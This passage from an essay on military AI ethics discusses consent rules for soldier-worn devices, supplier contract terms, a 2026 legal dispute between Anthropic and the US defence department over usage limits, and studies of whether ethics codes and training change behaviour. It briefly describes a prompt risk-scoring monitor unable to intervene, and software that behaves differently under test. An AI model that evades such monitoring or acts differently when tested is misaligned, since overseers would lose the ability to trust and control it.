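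Sometimes the check will do more harm than good. A unit can find out by recording how many targets escaped during the check and how many false flags it caught. If the first number is high and the second is close to zero for a particular type of target, the commander has good evidence for shortening the check for that type. Without those records, neither the commander who wants to cut the check nor the lawyer who wants to keep it has evidence of its effect.

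## Wearable and implanted systems: consent, health and removal

Tired operators catch fewer of the video aid's mistakes, so a unit has good reason to find out who is tired. Suppose it buys a headband that reads electrical signals from the scalp and passes an operator's flags to a colleague when the operator seems drowsy. This may make the farmers below safer. But the headband also records the operator's brain activity and may cause headaches, and the operator may be under orders to wear it.

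| Device | Main risk to the wearer | What it can record | How it comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented-reality headset | Nausea, eye strain, sore neck | Where the soldier looks | In seconds, though the soldier loses the map too |
| Physiological monitor | Little physical risk | Heart rate, sleep, temperature | In seconds, though the records remain |
| Exoskeleton (a frame that supports the limbs) | Falls, strain on joints | Gait and load | Quickly, if the release works without power |
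| Neural implant | Infection, damaged tissue | Nerve or brain signals | By surgery |

An ethical risk assessment should cover these harms, since the system affects the wearer too. But an assessment doesn't give the wearer a say. Armed forces have mostly relied on the rules for medical and scientific research to do that.

### How Britain reviews research on its own personnel

The main British protection is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2024), a separate directive from JSP 936. It applies to research with human participants that the ministry undertakes, funds or sponsors, or that involves its staff, including research on operations. If a team wants to measure how the headband affects thirty drone operators, the study goes through these steps:

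1. The chief investigator, who leads the study, finds a sponsor to take overall responsibility. An officer of at least colonel's rank, or a civilian equivalent, signs for the ministry.
2. A scientific committee checks the design and the safety of the study, and whether the same soldiers are already in too many others.
3. The Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC) reviews the ethics and gives a favourable, unfavourable or provisional opinion.
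4. The sponsor gives permission to start. Researchers may not approach any volunteers before this.
5. Volunteers receive written information and normally have at least 24 hours to decide.

The two reviews can take three months together, according to Bosman (2022), in *MODREC Guidance for Suppliers*.

MODREC's voting members come from outside the ministry, and at least a third should be lay people. Military advisers can attend but not vote. The Director General of Defence Medical Services appoints the members, so MODREC is less independent than an outside body would be. However, the Health Research Authority's *Non-NHS Research Ethics Committees* confirms that the national authority for ethics committees recognises MODREC to review drug trials on armed forces personnel.

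MODREC's main limit is that it reviews a plan at one point in time. It can withdraw a favourable opinion, but the sponsor, the researchers' employer and the regulators are responsible for enforcement. If a sergeant tells a volunteer on the third day of a trial that quitting would look bad, MODREC will learn of it only if somebody reports it.

The Ministry of Defence's *MODREC Application Form* (2026) requires researchers to explain any special pressures that could make it hard to refuse to take part, with subordinates given as the example. Researchers must tell volunteers whether taking part, or declining, could affect their careers. They also remove military ranks from the contact details, presumably so that rank doesn't discourage junior volunteers from asking questions. Each study needs an independent contact, either a doctor or a "volunteer advocate" from outside the research team.

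Volunteers can normally withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the model consent form states that nobody will hold this against them in later dealings with the ministry. This assurance is hard to check, because a corporal who leaves the study and misses a promotion two years later has almost no way to show that the two are connected.

### American rules on superiors

The American rules are more specific about who may be present during recruitment and consent. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* sets out the defence department's requirements, which the department amended in July 2025. Officers and supervisors may not influence their subordinates to take part in research. They also may not be present when researchers recruit those subordinates or ask for their consent, but they can volunteer for the research at a separate session.

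If a study carries more than minimal risk and researchers recruit people in a group, the institutional review board (the American equivalent of a research ethics committee) must appoint an ombudsperson. This person attends the recruitment and checks whether the researchers explain that taking part is voluntary.

The consent document must also describe any risk to a person's fitness for duty or security clearance. For the headband, this could be the most important warning, because a study of drowsiness might reveal a sleep disorder that ends someone's flying career.

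### Where research ends and equipment begins

Most of these protections apply only if the activity counts as research with human participants. The British ministry defines research as an attempt to gain new knowledge that can be generalised or transferred. People who test equipment count as participants only if the equipment also keeps them alive during the test, as a diving regulator does, or if the effect on them is a key output and the team collects human data. Bosman tells suppliers that a project needs no approval if the person is there only "as a vehicle for the equipment" and nobody collects human data.

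| Activity with the headband | Does MODREC review it? |
|---|---|
| Soldiers report whether it fits under a helmet | No |
| Researchers measure whether it causes headaches, and publish the results | Yes |
| Testers record mental workload in order to improve the design | Unclear |
| The Army issues it to every drone operator | No |

The third row is unclear because the Ministry of Defence's documents are inconsistent. A table in the guidance volume, *JSP 536 Governance of Research Involving Human Participants* (2022), lists perceived mental workload among the data that an equipment evaluation may record without review. The directive, however, treats behavioural and psychometric measurements as human data, which need review if the effect on the person is a key output.

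The investigator and the sponsor decide whether a project needs review by the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC), and both probably want the trial to start soon. They can ask MODREC for a non-binding opinion. Bosman warns that not submitting a project is sometimes riskier than submitting it.

The label also affects compensation. The ministry's no-fault scheme pays injured volunteers roughly what a court would award for negligence, but they don't have to prove negligence, and they are paid even if they were warned of the risk. The scheme covers only studies with a favourable opinion from MODREC, so a soldier hurt in an "equipment evaluation" would have to use the general armed forces compensation scheme or sue.

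Britain and the United States also treat a soldier's everyday danger differently. The British ministry exempts studies of new features or techniques if personnel follow standard procedures and the documented risk is no higher than in their routine job. Because a paratrooper's routine job is dangerous, this could exempt a lot of risky research. The American rules don't let researchers use the dangers of military duty to classify an experiment as minimal risk, which seems the better approach. But they don't count operational test and evaluation as human research, even though many wearable devices are first used by a large group of soldiers in those tests.

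The last row of the table matters most. Thirty volunteers get an information sheet, a day to think and a right to withdraw, but 5,000 operators are then ordered to wear the headband. If it triggers seizures in one wearer in 500, a study of thirty people has only about a 6% chance (1 − 0.998³⁰) of including even one case, while the 5,000 operators would include about ten. The harm would therefore probably first be discovered among people who never consented.

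### The US Army's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that Microsoft adapted from its HoloLens for the US Army, is the best-known military wearable with reported effects on its users. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that most soldiers in a 2022 trial had at least one symptom of physical impairment, including disorientation, dizziness, eye strain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. Bloomberg reported that over 80% of those who felt discomfort did so within three hours. The soldiers also hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them than with their existing equipment.

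The Army had Microsoft redesign the headset, and the defence company Anduril took over the programme in 2025. Testing caught the problem before the Army issued the headset widely, which is a point in favour of the system. But this was an easy case, because the headset made soldiers feel ill and fight worse, so no commander would want it. A headset that improved soldiers' shooting but gave one wearer in five a migraine would be much harder to stop on test results alone.

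No short trial can show what years of wear do to a neck or to eyesight, either.

### Policies on human enhancement

Once a device is in service, any right to refuse it must have a basis outside research rules. Three European and NATO documents have tried to define the limits.

France acted first, when its defence minister, Florence Parly, set up an ethics committee in January 2020. The committee's first report, on the augmented soldier, appeared that December (IRSEM, 2021). The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) accepts that weapons, vision equipment and training have always been "augmentations" in a sense. It focuses on newer medical treatments, prosthetics and implants, including ones that could track a soldier's location or connect the soldier to weapons, according to CNN's *French army gets ethical go-ahead for bionic soldiers* (2020).

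The committee also set limits. It rejected changes that would damage a soldier's sense of humanity or control over the use of force, the trade site OODA Loop reports. It also ruled out cognitive implants that would impair free will, and changes that would hinder a return to civilian life. Parly said at the time that France had no immediate plans for invasive technology.

*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, a May 2021 joint study by British and German defence ministry planners, proposes thinking of the person as a platform, much as planners think of a ship or an aircraft. It suggests that there may be a moral obligation to augment people where this promotes their well-being or protects them from new threats. The study is a concept paper and is not binding. Still, such an obligation is hard to reconcile with a right to refuse, and would better suit a ministry that wanted to order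 personnel to accept augmentation.

NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement is the clearest on consent. Allies commit to using enhancement technologies on their personnel only with explicit and informed consent. This covers ordinary use as well as research, so on paper the 5,000 operators have the same consent protection as the thirty volunteers.

NATO's definition of human enhancement covers any intervention, biological or not, that lets people operate beyond normal human limits. Read literally, that includes night-vision goggles, and no army will ask each soldier's permission to issue those. Members will have to narrow the definition, but NATO's strategy gives little guidance on how. It calls reversibility, invasiveness and heritability "essential considerations" but does not use any of them to set the limit.

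NATO wants stringent safety procedures before use and notes that these technologies can affect women and men differently. For example, an exoskeleton that fits the average man may strain a smaller woman's hips. NATO applies existing biometrics policies to the data and worries chiefly about adversaries obtaining biological records, though a soldier may worry more about a promotion board seeing them.

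NATO lists addiction, social isolation, discrimination and changes in mood among the risks after service, and wants allies to identify them early and keep reducing them. Its position is softer than that of the French committee, which would rule out an implant that made civilian life harder. Under the NATO strategy, such an implant would go to medical, legal and policy officials for review, and NATO says only that good governance "could require" this.

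Later documents have not added much. The American biotechnology commission, NSCEB (2024), agreed with NATO on safety and informed consent, with a caveat about what individual members may do. NATO (2025) was still asking how to define human enhancement and how its principles should guide responsible use in its agenda for an October 2025 conference session. These questions may only have been prompts for discussion, but NATO would probably have chosen different ones if it had already settled the answers.

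### Can a soldier freely consent?

Consent is free only if the person could have refused without suffering for it. A commander controls a soldier's postings, leave and promotion, and a soldier who turns down the headband may also feel that the rest of the crew is carrying the extra risk. A signature obtained within a chain of command may therefore reflect obedience rather than agreement. Keeping officers out of the room while soldiers decide helps, but in a crew of six, everyone will soon know who refused.

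The worry has some basis in American history. In 1958 the US Army secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered to test protective clothing. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that Stanley could not sue for damages, because the injuries arose from military service.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration allowed the Pentagon to give troops a nerve gas pretreatment and a botulinum toxin vaccine without their consent, although the agency had approved neither for that purpose. A serviceman sued and lost, and Congress later gave only the president the power to waive consent in such cases.

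A federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccination in 2003 and again in 2004 because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. Legally, that made it an experimental product that troops could refuse. The FDA then approved that use, and the Pentagon made vaccination compulsory again for many troops. The Pentagon also discharged more than 8,000 people for refusing covid vaccines before Congress made it drop that requirement.

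In these later cases, the right to refuse depended on whether the regulator had approved the product, not on what the soldier wanted. Refusing an approved product can end a soldier's career. The precedents concern drugs and vaccines, and it is quite unclear how a court would apply them to a headset.

The main objection to requiring consent is that soldiers already accept ordered risks. A lieutenant can lawfully send a platoon across a field under fire, so it seems odd that the same lieutenant should need a soldier's permission to fit a head-worn sensor. In a volunteer army, recruits agreed to ordered risks when they joined. Refusal can also endanger others, as when a drowsy operator declines to wear a headband that monitors alertness and then fails to notice that the system has wrongly flagged a tractor as a target.

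Soldiers can already be ordered to cross a field under fire, and this is a convincing argument for ordering them to wear helmets and probably a well-tested headset. The argument weakens as the device becomes harder to remove. An implant stays in the soldier's body after the fight, so its risks can continue when the danger of crossing the field has ended. A recruit who signed up at eighteen accepted the known dangers of soldiering, but it is hard to read that as consent to brain surgery for a device nobody had invented yet. An officer is also qualified to make the military judgment behind an order under fire, but the risk of an electrode is a medical question.

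A sensible policy would let commanders order people to wear a device if the wearer can take it off unaided, testers have measured its effects on people like the wearer, and doctors expect no lasting harm. Anything that enters the body, alters mood or judgment, or may outlast a soldier's service should require individual consent. The headband easily meets the physical conditions, but the data it records raises separate concerns.

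### Clauses a policy needs

**Refusal without penalty.** Someone who declines a device that needs consent should keep their rank, pay and prospects, and move to an equivalent job if their current one requires the device. They should give their answer to a doctor outside the chain of command. The ministry should publish the refusal rate. If one person in ten would rather not have an implant, and everyone feels free to refuse, the chance that nobody in a group of sixty refuses is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. A refusal rate of zero might mean that the device is very popular, but it should prompt a check on whether people felt free to refuse.

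**Limits on body and brain data.** Suppose operators are drowsy 5% of the time, and the headband detects 90% of drowsy minutes but also raises a false alarm in 10% of alert ones. Only about 32% of its alarms are then correct, because alert minutes far outnumber drowsy ones. Most of the aid's flags can be wrong for the same reason. A commander who used the alarms for discipline would mostly punish people who were alert. The policy should let the unit use the data to pass on flags and correct shift lengths, but forbid its use in appraisals and promotions. The unit should delete raw signals after a fixed period, perhaps thirty days, unless an inquiry needs them. The hard case is an inquiry into a wrongful strike, where the record might show that the operator was exhausted. Investigators should then also look at who wrote the roster.

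Wearers must be able to take a device off in an emergency, and units should practise this with the power off. For an implant, the ministry should agree before surgery to pay for its removal at any time, including after discharge, and should tell the soldier plainly if removal would be riskier than leaving it in. In civilian medicine, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete electronics in their eyes.

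**Long-term care.** The ten seizures among 5,000 operators might happen in different towns, years after the operators left the service, so each family doctor would see only one. A register of everyone who wore or received a device, with regular health checks, would make it possible to link the cases. The no-fault scheme for research already accepts claims up to three years after a doctor documents late symptoms. Soldiers who wore the device under orders should get at least the same terms, since they had less choice than the research volunteers.

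## Contracts with suppliers, and whose limits apply

A ministry's ethical policy binds its own staff, but it binds a manufacturer only if the contract includes the policy's requirements. The contract terms therefore largely determine whether a veteran can get an obsolete implant repaired, or whether a drone crew hears about a new fault in the video aid.

### What the contract should require

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the project team may have to arrange extra testing itself. The table lists the main requirements, each with an invented clause for the video aid.

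| Subject | What the ministry requires | Possible clause for the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Suppliers must show that they can deliver the level of confidence the use needs | The company hands over raw trial results for each kind of terrain |
| Data | Someone must document where all training and test data came from | The company lists the source of all footage and who labelled it |
| Third-party software | Suppliers must argue convincingly that it does not undermine confidence | The company names every outside component and any limits on its use |
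| Model documentation | Assumptions, known errors and operating conditions must come with the model | Each version has a model card, with the warning about snow on the first page |
| Access | Contracts should consider access to data and algorithms for the system's whole life | Ministry testers may run their own footage on any version |
| Updates | Ministry teams must retest; the supplier chapter has no duty of notice | The company gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available |
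| Incidents | The supplier chapter has no duty to report them | The company reports any serious fault within three days, whichever customer found it |

The last two rows are the weakest. A team that copied only the supplier chapter into its contract could finish testing version 4 of the aid just as the company released version 5.

Access to the training footage matters most when the ministry's relationship with the supplier ends. If the company closes and the ministry has no right to the footage, another firm can't easily retrain the aid for snow. The ministry also tells teams to check whether foreign export controls cover the data as well as the model, since an American supplier might be allowed to export the finished aid but not the footage used to train it.

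British organisations have struggled to agree such terms consistently, and the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on responsible AI recorded "a pressing need for more consistent contract terms". Some suppliers were exceptionally conscientious, but their capability varied. The ministry warned of duplicated work and frustrated suppliers, especially where an organisation doesn't know enough about AI to be a good customer.

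Inconsistent terms can also be dangerous. Suppose the Army and the Navy both buy the aid, but only the Army's contract requires the company to report faults. The Navy's operators could go on trusting a version that the Army has already withdrawn. The ministry suggested using the government's existing supplier questionnaires and model cards, and encouraged its responsible AI officers to develop contract terms with their commercial teams. Each of the seventeen organisations could then end up with different terms, so one standard set of clauses would be an easy improvement.

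### Systems built by allies

If an ally lends Britain its own version of the aid, the responsible AI officer of the organisation that receives it must make sure the aid meets British policy, which includes having a statement of AI ethics assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The officer "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with British policy, but the ministry accepts that some allies may not.

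The difference is understandable, since Britain can't supervise another country's army. But a farmer is no safer when an ally, rather than Britain, flies a British aid over snow. Britain could at least make the limit on use over snow a condition of the loan.

The case is harder when a flag reaches a British commander from an ally's drone over a shared network. No British unit has handled the software, yet the commander may act on the flag. The ministry's rules on allied AI extend to outputs and related data, so the officer's check arguably applies too. The commander would need to know at least the ally's error rates and whether a person had already checked the flag.

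### The American dispute of 2026

A ministry can use a contract to impose limits on a company, but in the United States a company tried to keep limits on the defence department. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out many undisputed facts.

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. However, Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

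In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving AI models to its staff. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026. In the Department of War's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

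Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

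Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had justified the determination, emailed Anthropic about new contract language, saying they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

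Michael's memo gave four reasons for the designation: Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, it insisted on terms stricter than the law, it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and it had become hostile in the press.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the department had relied on two different statutes.

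In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The first statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government did not rebut the evidence that Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude once the department has installed it. By then the department had shifted its argument to the risk of Anthropic tampering with a future version, but the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it.

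The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the case under the second statute, a 2018 procurement security law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised functions. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

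On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws, but the judges disagree about how much distrust can justify. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair description, but it applies to every supplier's large language model, and the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than the others. Rao's description also lends some support to Anthropic's argument that nobody should trust such a model with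 weapons yet.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June, while both cases were under way, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available. Agencies must buy from several vendors to avoid depending on one. The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's policy, National Security Memorandum 25, and its accompanying guidance.

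The memorandum's most important rule for suppliers is that no company may be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or to modify one materially without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This covers subcontractors too. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing. They must report waivers to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

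*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the termination rule as covering any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The White House probably intended that, but the rule's text is less clear. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not disable or alter a model that the department had installed. Anthropic's usage policy would count as a power to "prevent use" only if that phrase were read broadly, perhaps to include a company's ability to ask a court to enforce its policy. Freedberg also notes that the waiver would accommodate the National Security Agency, which was reportedly using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

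Agencies must still test their AI systems, may not use them for unlawful surveillance, and must hold commanders accountable. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

The rule on modifications is good whatever its motive, because it gives the department the control over updates that the British supplier chapter lacks. But it fits awkwardly with the January strategy, in which Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. At ten trials a day, testers could run about 210 trials in the 21 or so working days available. Even if the system passed them all, this would show only that its failure rate was below about 1.4%.

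### Should suppliers be able to set limits?

The case for government control starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor's power to withhold its technology or attach conditions to it creates operational risk, even if the vendor never intends sabotage.

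Practical problems support this view. A command post may run software from a dozen companies, and its staff can't plan around a different set of limits for each one. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If they did propose that, it would be unworkable in a fight that lasts minutes.

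Anthropic gave two arguments for its limits, and they deserve different weight. The first, about reliability, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and that a surveillance task might collect more about Americans than the user intended. A maker often knows its model's failures better than any customer does, and its claims about them can be tested. The second argument was about values and law. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that dropping its limits would betray the company's purpose. Many people would agree, but engineers have no special authority on that question, and legislators are better placed to settle it.

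Both sides could have got what they wanted without the designation. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin held that the department could choose any vendor it liked. A company can refuse to sell for a purpose it thinks unsafe, and a government that rejects those terms can decline to buy. The department's best reply is that Claude was also built into other contractors' products, so not renewing one contract would not have removed it.

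Punishing the refusal can deter other suppliers from disclosing weaknesses, which the argument from democracy does not take into account. An ethical policy relies on such disclosures, like the one the video aid's maker made about snow. If a company can lose all its defence business after insisting that its product is not ready, others have a strong reason to stay silent about their own products. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

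### What "lawful use" leaves open

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement, the local station WFMD reports. If so, the two sides wanted much the same thing in practice. They still couldn't agree on wording, which mattered because a statement of present intentions is weaker than a contract and "any lawful use" leaves several questions open.

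A clause allowing any lawful use does not settle how reliable a system must be. No law specifically forbids flying the video aid over snow, so a company that had accepted the clause could warn against doing so but could not prohibit it. A use can also be lawful but prohibited by the department's own policy. The department can rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons, so a use that it prohibits now could later become available under the same contract.

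Surveillance is harder still, because each of a thousand purchased records about a person may be lawful to hold, but the law barely addresses a model that combines them into a daily record of what everyone in a city does. The department's lawyers would usually make the first judgment, and the supplier might never learn what they decided.

There is little public evidence of how other suppliers handle these questions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei leads a competitor and was writing at a very bad time for it, so his criticism doesn't show whether the layer works.

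If a technical safeguard of this kind lets the supplier block a use, the arrangement seems to conflict with Memorandum 11. A safeguard that the department can switch off, however, lasts only as long as the department wants it. The government version of Claude had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

A contract for the video aid could handle limits better by separating the company's evidence about the aid from permission to use it. The company would list the conditions in which it had tested the aid but could not switch it off. The unit could use the aid outside those conditions only if the accountable officer had read the test results and signed to accept the risk. An inspector with security clearance, independent of both sides, would check those signatures once a year and tell the company whether the ministry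 had kept to the terms.

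## Whether the policies change behaviour

The policy requires officers in the drone unit to sign a form each time they fly with the video aid outside its tested conditions. An inspector who visits once a year can count the signatures to check compliance, but can't tell from them whether any of those officers read the test results or ever kept the aid switched off because of them.

A policy can have four separate effects, and a unit can achieve one without the next.

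| Outcome | What it would mean for the video aid | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | A published rule requires operators to check every flag | Read the rule |
| People follow the procedure | Operators record a check for every flag | Inspect the logs |
| Decisions differ | Operators reject false flags that they would otherwise have accepted | Compare units with and without the rule |
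| Harm falls | Fewer attacks hit farmers | Count wrongful attacks over several years |

Most of the public evidence concerns the first two rows. The second row is a poor guide to the third because an operator who spends four seconds on each flag can still leave a perfect log, and a careful crew may forget the paperwork.

### What defence organisations report about themselves

The main British evidence is the October 2025 report on the seventeen organisations that have a responsible AI senior officer, in which the Ministry of Defence describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Eleven months after JSP 936 came out, over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but as many as eight had not. Some of those eight may have had little need for training, since a minority of organisations reported that they were not yet using AI.

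The directive prompted several organisations to rewrite their internal policies. The ministry adds that it allowed project teams to proceed with more confidence. If so, the policy has changed behaviour, but by speeding up adoption. The report contains no example of a project that a team stopped, delayed or redesigned for an ethical reason. Such an example would have been better evidence that the principles affect decisions.

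Every organisation reported a shortage of qualified staff in its statement, which makes it harder to believe that the procedures run well everywhere. In some organisations, technical experts help the responsible officer on top of their ordinary jobs. The ministry also concedes that turning high-level policy into usable guidance for particular systems "remains an ongoing task".

All of this is self-reported. The organisations wrote the statements, and the ministry summarised them. It doesn't report that an auditor checked the evidence behind any of them. It concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, a claim that no outsider can test without knowing how many systems there are. The summary also promises action on the report's recommendations, yet the published text has no list of them. (One procedure is visibly working. JSP 936 requires a label on anything produced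 with AI, and the report ends with a note that its writers used AI for spell checks and summaries.)

The American evidence is less flattering. Staff on four of the ten Pentagon projects in GAO's survey said that none of their requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. This is easier to believe because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But GAO asked about requirements, so the answers still concern procedure rather than behaviour.

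### Does reading a code change what developers choose?

Many engineers encounter the ministry's principles as a short text, much like a professional code of ethics. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading such a text changes ethical decisions. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, each imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer.

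About half the participants, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code with the option to open the full text. Everyone then chose one of two actions, or "unsure", for each of eleven dilemmas.

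The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the eleven dilemmas. The result was the same after McNamara and colleagues excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company's page.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleanly only during them. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 of 49 (43%) were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) of those who had not seen it.

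The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. If half of the professionals would normally choose the better action and the code raised that to 60%, a comparison of groups of 49 and 56 would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference. Some dilemmas also left almost no room for improvement. In one about taking company data home, 59 of the 63 students chose the safe option. Participants also only said what they would do, and none were under pressure from a manager to deliver software.

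The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code adds to a general statement of values. This is arguably the right question for a ministry that already has such statements. Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

In a side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen story when asked afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, so the students who knew it may simply have been more attentive to ethics. But it would take little effort to begin the video aid's training with an account of a strike on a tractor, instead of the five principles, and see whether operators do better.

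### Ethics training in a combat brigade

The strongest evidence that an ethics programme can affect soldiers comes from Iraq and does not involve AI. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. A general had ordered new training in response to surveys in 2006 and 2007, in which 13–14% of soldiers in Iraq admitted damaging private property unnecessarily.

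Seven to eight months into a fifteen-month deployment, the brigade's senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught their own subordinates, and so on down to the most junior soldiers. Small groups watched short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed them for 60 to 90 minutes in total, using a script that covered looting, the killing of non-combatants and the reporting of violations.

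The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers, surveyed three to four months into the deployment, with answers from 421 soldiers surveyed three to four months after the training.

| Soldiers who reported this | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
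| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Unit members ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% | Yes |

The share of soldiers who had faced ethical situations they didn't know how to respond to also fell, from 30% to 11%. This is an improvement on ordinary training. Thompson and Jetly (2014) recount in *Battlefield ethics training* that about 80% of soldiers and marines in the 2006 survey had received training on how to treat non-combatants, but about 25% still met situations where they were unsure what to do, a problem that attendance records would not have shown.

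The study's main weakness is that it had no control group, because every brigade under the general's command received the training. The researchers also couldn't follow individual soldiers, because the surveys were anonymous. The earlier answers came from a separate sample of the brigade, although Thompson and Jetly describe them as coming from "these same soldiers".

Soldiers' answers may have changed more than their conduct. A soldier who has just heard a sergeant condemn looting may be less willing to admit to it, even anonymously. Soldiers also reported seeing less mistreatment by others, which is harder to explain this way, though they may have wanted to protect their unit's reputation.

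Warner and colleagues argue that time alone would have increased misconduct, since soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq generally reported more of it. But the questions about combat seem to have covered the whole deployment, and 51% of the soldiers surveyed about eleven months in had come under attack or ambush, compared with 50% of those surveyed after three or four months. The later months may therefore have been much quieter. Combat exposure was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the study, so a lull could account for some of the improvement.

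Even so, a fall of almost two-thirds in admitted property damage is large, and I expect the training caused some of it. Warner and colleagues credit the discussions with leaders more than the films. A commander and crew in a drone unit could easily copy the format by going through six recorded flags and arguing about which to accept.

Recent experiments on automation bias, including the one with West Point cadets, measure how people treat a machine's advice but don't test whether a policy changes that behaviour. No randomised trial of a defence AI policy appears to be public.

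### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

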